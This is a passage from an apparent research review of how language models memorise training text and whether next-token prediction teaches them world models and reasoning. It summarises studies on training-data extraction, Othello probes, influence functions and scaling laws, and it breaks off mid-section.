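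The definition of memorisation determines whether more training data appears to increase or reduce it. As Ghosh and colleagues increased the training set from 16 strings to 1,024, the models predicted new strings better. Recollection went up because the loss on more strings fell below the fixed threshold, while contextual memorisation went down because a model that has learned the language better can predict more of a string without training on it.

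Even if a model has to memorise something to learn well, ordinary training can make it memorise more than it needs to. The researchers left out of training the strings that a model already predicted best, and put them back if it began to forget them. This reduced contextual memorisation, and the average loss on new strings was about the same or lower.

### Passages that models can recite

Some passages count as memorised without any subtle definition, because the model can write them out. Two studies in 2022 showed that larger models do this more. Both used models that are now old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

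In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked memorisation as they trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top guess, so their measure is accuracy on the training text and includes tokens predicted by generalisation. Larger models needed fewer passes over the text to get 90% of the tokens right, got more right before their loss on new text started to rise, and forgot less afterwards.

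Tirumala and colleagues found that models learned nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives. They suggested that names and numbers act as labels for particular documents, as the name "Marian Pryce" would. To test this, they put a unique number at the start of every training example, and the model memorised the examples faster.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test. They gave a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested the GPT-Neo family, which had up to 6 billion parameters, on a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. The share of passages completed rose by 19 percentage points for a tenfold increase in model size. Passages were also easier to extract when they appeared more often in the training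 data or when the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of passages from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts.

To check that this wasn't just better prediction, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The difference must come largely from memorisation. From an ordinary sample without the extra repeats, they estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of its training data. They expected the problem to grow with scale unless developers took action.

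*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that estimates from earlier research of the share of training sequences that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model, the data and the method. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) applied a test like Carlini and colleagues' to recent open models. OLMo 3 reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 1.3% of attempts, and Comma did so in 2.2%.

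Repetition accounts for most of Comma's score. The rate was 0.9% for passages that appeared once in its training data and 48.5% for those that appeared ten or more times. Only 26 of the 1,000 prompts came from passages repeated that often, but they produced almost 60% of the successes. With so few prompts, the 48.5% figure is uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

The capacity arithmetic also suggests that repeated or predictable text accounts for many of these successes. If the invented 8-billion-parameter model had memorised 1% of its 15 trillion tokens, and each token took the usual 2.4 bits, it would need about 350 billion bits, or twelve times its capacity. But a licence that appears on a million web pages needs to be stored only once, and a list of consecutive numbers takes up almost no space.

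Morris and colleagues' results support their objection to treating recitation as proof of memorising. With small training sets, their models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With large sets free of duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so generalisation could explain everything they reproduced.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) accepts part of this objection. A model asked to copy a passage pasted into its prompt will succeed whether or not it trained on that passage, so its success is not evidence of memorisation. The paper proposes measuring how likely the model is to reproduce similar text from outside the training data, and counting a training passage as extracted only if the model is clearly more likely to reproduce the training passage.

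*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) similarly compares models trained on certain code samples with a reference model. It attributes the near-exact reproduction of 0.3–1.0% of the samples to this training. The figure was up to 50% lower in the smaller OLMo-3-7B, so the effect of size that Carlini and colleagues found still appears in recent models.

### Whole books

When average memorisation is about 1%, a model can still have memorised a few documents almost completely. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a pattern in a model fine-tuned on medical questions. The model memorised very little of most examples but heavily memorised a few, some of them early in training when the average loss was still high. Small samples can miss such cases. If a model has memorised 10 examples out of 10,000, a random sample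 of 500 will contain none of them about 60% of the time.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured specific books. They tested 14 models on 200 books, moving through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they took 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50, would produce exactly the next 50:

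$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

They counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%. This is a high threshold, because *p* is the product of 50 token probabilities and is normally far smaller. To reach 0.1%, the model has to give the right token a probability of about 87% on average. The passage's total log loss is then at most 10 bits, compared with around 118 bits for 50 tokens of ordinary text at the estimated floor.

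Most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced the whole book almost perfectly.

Tests that require an exact match miss some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes passages that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly under the test's settings. For one passage, the model had an 86% chance of producing a version that differed from the original by no more than five small edits. Larger models were again more likely to reproduce memorised text.

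Commercial models can hold whole books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two copyrighted books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model.

Memorising a book takes up little of a model's capacity. A book of 100,000 tokens contains about 240,000 bits that the model couldn't have predicted, at the usual 2.4 bits per token. By the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store about 250 billion bits, so the book would use roughly a millionth of its capacity. Reciting a few famous books is a serious problem for copyright, but memorising them takes up too little capacity to explain why a model reasons badly. If unwanted information does crowd out reasoning, it must consist mostly of the far more numerous rare facts and surface habits that extraction tests aren't designed to find.

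## What prediction training leaves inside a model

A model that recites nothing from its training data could still rely on shallow correlations between words. Defenders of next-token prediction claim that it does better, producing internal representations of the things the text is about. Researchers can test this by examining a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text.

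### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover a property of the input from a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model tracks who is speaking in a play. They record its activations at thousands of points in many plays, label each point with the speaker, and train the probe on most of these examples while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe can identify the speaker in the examples they held back, the activations contain that information.

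A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A non-linear probe can combine activations in more complicated ways, so it finds information that a linear probe misses, but it may also do some of the computation itself. Even an untrained network, whose parameters are random, passes on some information about its input, so researchers also train probes on one for comparison.

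A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, then check whether the model's prediction changes to match. If it does, the representation helps to cause the prediction.

### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know the colours of discs all over the board, and these keep changing.

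In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white.

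| Model | Top prediction was an illegal move | Squares the best non-linear probe got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

Memorised games can't explain these results. Li and colleagues trained another model on synthetic games, leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the model still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

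They then tested whether the model used the board that the probe had found. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from before the change and would partly undo it. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, they took the model's top eight predictions, then counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

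Over 1,000 positions, the intervention cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The intervention worked at least as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, which the model can't have learned from its training games. There it cut the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

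Linear probes did badly in these experiments, getting at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the current player, rather than whether it is black or white. A simplified example with a single activation shows how this defeats a linear probe for colour:

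| Current player | Disc | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

A black disc goes with +1 on half of the turns and −1 on the other half, so no fixed weight can turn this number into a colour. When Nanda and colleagues asked their linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. They could also change the model's board with a single addition:

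$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at a chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. This change worked as well as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors on average.

But the board doesn't explain all of the model's behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves before the layer where its board was complete. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses shortcuts, because few squares are empty late in the game and most of those are legal moves. Changing the board still changed the model's late-game predictions, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts. A model can therefore learn the process behind its data and still rely on cruder rules where they predict well enough.

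Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations, so they tested whether they could map one model's activations onto another's. The match was close, which suggests that models with different designs had learned similar features of the board. With all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%, much higher than it would be if each move had an independent 0.1% chance of error.

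Their results also bear on the claim that stored knowledge distracts a model. Most of the models did worse at Othello if they had already trained on ordinary language. GPT-2's error rate on championship games was 13.6% with this earlier training and 5.6% without it, but Mistral's was slightly lower with it, at 3.3% compared with 4.2%.

Synthetic Othello is close to an ideal case for defenders of prediction. The moves are random, so a model can't lower its loss by learning players' habits. Almost all it can learn is which moves are legal, and no trivia takes up capacity it could use to represent the board. Championship games do contain habits, and there were far fewer of these games to train on. Li and colleagues' probe recovered a much less accurate board from the model trained on them.

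### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model can predict legal moves without knowing much about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because a column is rarely full.

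They therefore propose two stricter tests for worlds with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both (compression). When two sequences lead to different states and a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should accept it after that sequence and reject it after the other (distinction).

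Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models they had trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination, then directions such as "north" and "east". One model trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Next turn legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score |
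|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.7 billion | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Random | 4.7 billion | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 |

A perfect compression score is 1. The models scored very well on the older tests, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But the models often accepted different continuations after two routes that led to the same place.

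Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's directions implied. Even the map from the model trained on random routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when they added random errors to true routes at the same rate as the model's own errors, the resulting map stayed much closer to the real one.

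These faults mattered when the models had to take detours. The researchers replaced some of a model's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With 1% of turns replaced, the model that trained on shortest routes completed 66% of its journeys, down from 99%. With 10% replaced, it completed 6%. The model that trained on random routes still completed 93% with half of its turns replaced.

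A model could get some of these low scores even if it had learned its data well. The tests count a turn as accepted only if the model gives it a probability of at least 1%. A model trained on shortest routes lowers its loss by giving almost no probability to legal turns that those routes never take. The third model's random routes provide much more evidence about such turns, so its compression score of 0.50 is harder to explain this way.

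On the same tests, the Othello model that Li and colleagues trained on synthetic games had a compression score of 0.98, and the one they trained on championship games scored 0.00. The synthetic model had much more training data, but the taxi results suggest that variety matters too. The taxi model trained on routes with traffic had 14 times as many tokens as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and more parameters, but its compression score was no better. Web text is probably closer in variety to championship games than to random ones, because people write with a purpose and never write most possible sentences.

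Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were consistent with each set. Its compression score was 0.21, while the best score, from Qwen 1.5 110B, was 0.53. All of these models are now old, and the test depended on their written answers, so it can't show whether they had a coherent representation that they failed to use.

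### Concepts inside Claude

Researchers know the true state of an Othello game or a taxi journey, but nobody has a complete list of what a large language model might represent. So *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the model's vocabulary. Studying Anthropic's Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues look for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

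For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones, then average the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying $h_{\ell,t}$ by $J_\ell$, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations tend to make the model output. On a single prompt, activations might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that prompt, and averaging across prompts removes most such effects. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens.

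When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in its middle layers, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, the lens indicated that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its raw sequence. This fits the case for prediction, because representing how far a task has got, or what a piece of code will do wrong, helps a model predict later text.

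When Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many simple inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning in its activations. This intervention, like Merullo and colleagues' deletion of memorised text, damaged some abilities much more than others, so these abilities depend on partly different representations.

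Prediction training doesn't account for everything the lens shows, because Claude has also gone through post-training. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished model with its base model and found that post-training had changed the contents of these representations. While processing a user's message, the finished model already represented an assistant's reactions to it, such as empathy or concern about safety. The comparison suggests that pretraining built much of the structure and that post-training changed how the model used it.

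In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers consider its picture approximate and incomplete. Most of the model's features lie outside the set it identifies, but that doesn't establish that most of the network does routine work, as critics could argue. Counting features doesn't show how much capacity that work takes, or how much of it the reasoning depends on.

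Some people outside Anthropic have examined the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The "global workspace" in the study's title comes from a neuroscience theory, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They questioned one of the researchers during the study, and some of their questions led to changes in it.

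### Which documents a model draws on

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to trace its answers back to its training text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) did this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It examined whether the models answered reasoning questions by retrieving stored information, as they did factual ones.

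The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how its answer changed. That would cost far too much for millions of documents, so the researchers used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one document slightly more weight in training:

$$\text{influence}(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A document has a positive influence if learning to predict it better would also make the answer more likely. The formula divides by the curvature because training moves parameters less in directions where the loss rises steeply.

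Ruis and colleagues calculated the influence of 5 million documents, each 512 tokens long, on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points and simple equations. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question for its answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
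|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained steps of the solution but weren't among the most influential, so the reasoning answers weren't simply missing from the documents.

For the reasoning questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. The 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for finding a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. The factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, as did control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. Each document also usually had less influence on a reasoning answer than on a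 factual one, per unit of information in the answer.

This is good evidence that prediction can teach a model a procedure, at least for simple mathematics. It also suggests that useful text is unevenly spread across sources. Wikipedia and trivia had the most influence on factual answers, while mathematics, code and the question-and-answer site StackExchange had the most influence on reasoning. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that models learn to calculate slopes only if the training mixture contains enough examples.

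But the 5 million documents were only a small sample of the pretraining data, so the study may have missed documents with even more influence on the reasoning answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the documents they found were clearly relevant and the correlations between questions were strong. Their estimates also ignored fine-tuning and treated the attention layers, which move information between positions, as fixed.

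A direct experiment gives their conclusion some support. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training language models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text improved the later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. The abstract data contained no facts about the world, so the gain must have come from something more general.

### Reconstructing images

Some of the strongest evidence against learning by prediction comes from research on images. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) studied autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, trained to minimise the squared error over all the pixels. They asked whether the features that help most with rebuilding a picture also help with recognising what it shows.

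Researchers broke a collection of pictures down into patterns and ranked these by how much of the variation in the pixels each one explained. When they kept only the top patterns, which explained 90% of the variation, a classifier identified the subject of 45% of new pictures. When they kept only the bottom patterns, which explained 20% and partly overlapped with the top set, it identified 55%. Autoencoders learned the top patterns first because these reduced the error fastest, and learned the more useful details much later.

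Reconstruction error also did not show whether a network had learned the useful details. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten kinds of picture, giving one of each pair an extra signal from the labels. The two autoencoders in each pair had the same reconstruction error, but accuracy at recognising the subject ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

Balestriero and LeCun leave text for future research, but there are reasons to expect a weaker effect there. Much of the effect in images came from backgrounds, since a large area of sky affects many more pixels than the bird in front of it. On pictures without backgrounds, reconstructing the image and recognising its subject needed much the same features. Writers leave out most of the background, so a sentence about a bird rarely describes the sky in detail.

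An autoencoder also receives the whole picture it has to rebuild, whereas a language model must predict a token it hasn't received. The closest equivalent for images is to hide parts of the picture and have the network fill them in. Balestriero and LeCun report that this raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from about 50% to 74%. The best size for the hidden patches depended on the pictures, and hiding parts could do harm where the two tasks already needed similar features. In their mathematical analysis, adding random noise to every pixel gave no benefit.

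The order of learning probably does carry over to language models. Grammar affects far more tokens than logic does, much as the sky takes up more pixels than the bird. But Balestriero and LeCun also found that an autoencoder with enough capacity can learn both kinds of feature if trained for long enough, so their result is better evidence that a model learns useful features late than that it never learns them.

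### Equal loss, different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) give the clearest evidence for text that the loss doesn't determine what a model learns. They trained models to fill in a hidden token in artificial text from the words on both sides of it, a task closely related to next-token prediction. Because they had generated the text themselves, they could calculate its irreducible entropy, the lowest loss possible, and tell when a model's loss had almost reached it.

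In one experiment, researchers pretrained models on sentences from an invented grammar, for which the lowest possible loss was 3.196. One was an ordinary model with 235 million parameters. Another had the same design but was trained to keep its pretraining loss low while doing badly on later tasks. After pretraining, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to identify the hidden grammatical categories behind each sentence. They also tested a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose only internal representation is the list of correct probabilities for the hidden tokens.

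| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training to do badly later | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the lowest possible loss but the worst results. The loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives, so two models that reach the same probabilities in different ways have the same loss. Similarly, a printed multiplication table and a calculator give the same answers to every multiplication in the table, but only the calculator can do others.

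Larger models also scored 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points higher on the later tasks than smaller models with nearly the same loss, across the three kinds of artificial text. Accuracy kept rising even after the loss had stopped falling. Something other than the objective must have led training to the more useful solutions.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training method. Each step uses a small random sample of text, and the text is partly unpredictable, so the parameters keep moving slightly even at the lowest possible loss. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, these movements gradually push a model towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less. In their experiments, flatter models did better on later tasks. The ordinary model had less than half the total curvature of the one they had trained to do badly.

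Liu and colleagues also give a simple example in which every training sentence has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model has to work out which kind is missing from one position. It can count both kinds with two artificial neurons, or it can combine many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both methods get every training sentence right, but only counting works on sequences where the numbers are unequal. For a small one-layer model, they prove that the flattest solution transfers perfectly to such sequences with high probability, given enough examples of the new task. This gives some support to Branwen's hope that training can favour general solutions, because it shows that they can be flatter than memorised ones.

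These experiments used models with at most 730 million parameters and text much simpler than the web's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't currently train a model on real text to the lowest possible loss. Above that minimum, a lower loss usually goes with better performance on later tasks, so loss remains a useful guide, though it doesn't determine which abilities a model will have.

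## Whether reasoning comes only after the trivia has been learned

On real text, models stay above the lowest possible loss, so their abilities depend on what they learn as the loss falls. If they learn trivia and local patterns first, they might learn to reason late or not at all. There is now enough evidence to check the forecasts that several people made about this in 2021.

### Stalling or a late surge

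The alignment researchers who expected models to learn grammar before logic described two possible futures. In both, loss at first falls along a regular curve, known as a scaling law, as developers add computing power. The two futures differ in how the curve ends.

In one possible future, progress stalls because the loss either settles above the entropy or approaches it so slowly that getting close enough would cost an absurd amount. These two cases would be hard to tell apart because nobody knows the entropy. Larger models would keep improving a little, but they would still be learning town names and typos, and developers would eventually give up. The researchers also thought that people, and the world people write about, might be too complicated to model even after the trivia had been learned. Transformers might be unable to learn long chains of reasoning at all, though the researchers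 doubted this because people who bet against neural networks had usually been wrong. If progress stalled, language models would never become dangerous enough to need aligning.

In the other future, reasoning surges late. The loss follows the curve down to the entropy, and reasoning improves only slowly through many tenfold increases in computing power while the model memorises ever more obscure names. Then the easy patterns run out and logic improves quickly. The loss curve would barely change, because logical steps affect so few tokens, but scores on reasoning tests would rise sharply. The researchers found this possibility alarming because people would underestimate the models until just before the surge.

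### Useful but no smarter

nost expected something different from either. Scaling, on this view, mostly removes noise from abilities that small models already have. Larger models would automate routine work with language, and people would build wonderful things with them. But their abstract reasoning would stay weak compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it".

This forecast came from reading tens of thousands of samples, many of them from a blogging program that nost ran on successively larger models. Each upgrade was barely noticeable. The larger models wrote for longer before they produced nonsense, but the nonsense was just as bad. In GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing. nost predicted that GPT-4 would still make this kind of mistake, but less often.

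nost also doubted that abilities arrive in stages. OpenAI researchers had asked models to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Mid-sized models answered "George Washington" to both questions, and only the largest got both right. This looks like a sudden grasp of what "second" means. But when nost gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and checked the predictions for each new name, the smaller models often had the right answer among their top ten.

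An ability can therefore grow steadily before it changes a model's top answer. If the probability of the right name rises from 2% to 10% and then to 50%, the loss falls by 2.3 bits at each step, but the top answer may change only at the second. However, the list of presidents is a weak test of reasoning, because a model could have memorised it.

### Skills in order of frequency

A smooth fall in loss is also compatible with abilities that really do appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, show how. They make three assumptions:

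- Knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta, and a model either has a piece or lacks it.
- Models learn the pieces that reduce the loss most first, so a larger model simply gets further down the same list.
- The share of tokens that depend on a piece falls as a power of its position on the list.

If each token depends on exactly one piece, the share that depends on piece number $k$ is

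$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the shares fall, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes them add up to 1. Suppose the loss on a token is $b$ if the model lacks the piece it needs and $a$ if the model has it. A model with the first $n$ pieces then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

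The sum is the share of tokens whose piece the model still lacks, and replacing it with an integral gives the expression on the right. The removable part of the loss therefore falls as a power of the number of pieces, and as the same power of model size if every piece takes up the same number of parameters. The model learns each skill suddenly, but the average over many skills is smooth.

Michaud and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of 0.083 for the smaller models in Pythia, a family of open language models. The table uses that value for three invented skills, on the assumption that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn each one.

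| Skill | Position on the list | One token in | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bracket | 10 | 153 | 153,000 |
| Naming a well-known capital | 1,000 | 22,400 | 22 million |
| Noticing that a proof assumes its conclusion | 1,000,000 | 40 million | 40 billion |

Learning the proof skill takes almost 1,800 times as much text as learning the capital, and a model 1,000 times larger. If the skill saves 5 bits each time a model uses it, learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.0000001 bits per token. These figures don't depend on how much people value the skill.

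The same numbers are evidence against a late surge in reasoning. After learning the first million pieces, a model would still have about 30% of its removable loss left, all from rarer pieces, so trivia never runs out. Each reasoning skill falls somewhere on the list between more common and rarer trivia, so a model should learn different kinds of reasoning at different times.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

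The pattern is less clear in real text. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across the Pythia models, they found some whose loss dropped at one particular model size, but most improved at several sizes, perhaps because they depend on several pieces at once. The researchers acknowledge that it could be simpler to suppose that learning is gradual and that there are no separate pieces.

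They also searched for the pieces directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, since tokens that rely on the same mechanism should affect the same parameters. One group contained numbers that continued a sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. The difference is within the uncertainty of at least 0.2, but an uncertainty that large makes the result only weak support for the theory. The theory also treats skills as independent, although a model probably can't check an algebra proof before it has learned some algebra.

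The shape of the loss curve can't settle the question, because a rival theory produces similar curves without any list of skills. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, derives the curve mainly from the design of the network:

$$L - L_0 \;=\; k_1\,w^{-1} + k_2\,d^{-1} + k_3\,T^{-1/3}$$

Here $L_0$ is the irreducible loss, $w$ is the network's width, $d$ is the number of layers, $T$ is training time, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are constants. Width matters because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, but less so in a wider network. Extra layers help mainly by averaging out errors. The formula fitted about 200 earlier training runs with an average error of 0.4%.

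Liu compares the older theories to putting bricks in a basket one at a time, and a language model to a bottle that holds many gases at once. In Liu's view, a larger model represents all its features more cleanly, rather than adding new ones as the older theories suggest. This is close to nost's idea that scaling removes noise, and it gives no reason to expect that a model must learn the trivia before it can reason.

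### Test scores and computing power

Test scores provide more direct evidence than the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of text. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks and found that accuracy $Q$ followed a simple formula:

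$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that guessing would score zero.

Under this formula, smooth progress can look like a jump. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and a small model gets 2% of questions right. Successive tenfold increases in computing power would raise the score to 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. Someone who tested only the models scoring 2% and 37% might conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

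Krajewski and colleagues checked the formula by fitting it to smaller training runs and predicting the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 2.6 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 5.6 |
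| All twelve | | 2.0 |

The arithmetic problems were the hardest to predict, but the same formula worked for general knowledge and for programming. This is evidence against a long wait followed by a surge, at least at these sizes, but it doesn't rule one out, because the predictions covered less than a tenfold increase in computing power. The researchers also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it describes how an ability grows once it has appeared, not when it first appears.

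Predicting the loss first and then accuracy from the loss worked less well, with an average error of 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula in the same comparison. Loss and accuracy were still closely related, and Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger error to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second.

The choice of text made a much bigger difference. In the main experiments, 15% of the tokens were code and 10% came from a collection of mathematical reasoning. The researchers then trained another set of models with the same objective on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. Accuracy on eight of the benchmarks still rose well above chance, but on code and mathematics the models did no better than guessing. This fits the frequency account, in which models learn a skill late if predicting the corpus rarely requires it, and it means developers can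 change the order of learning by changing the corpus.

### Uneven gains

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured whether scaling helps some kinds of text more than others. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, with budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. They then compared the error on each kind of text with the error on a baseline:

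$$\frac{E_{\text{other}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

Here $F$ is the computing power, $\gamma$ reflects the initial gap, and $\Delta\beta$ measures how the gap changes. A negative $\Delta\beta$ means the other kind of text is catching up.

They first looked at MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with science and technology subjects as the baseline. The table shows how far the other subjects trailed this baseline at the smallest and largest budgets.

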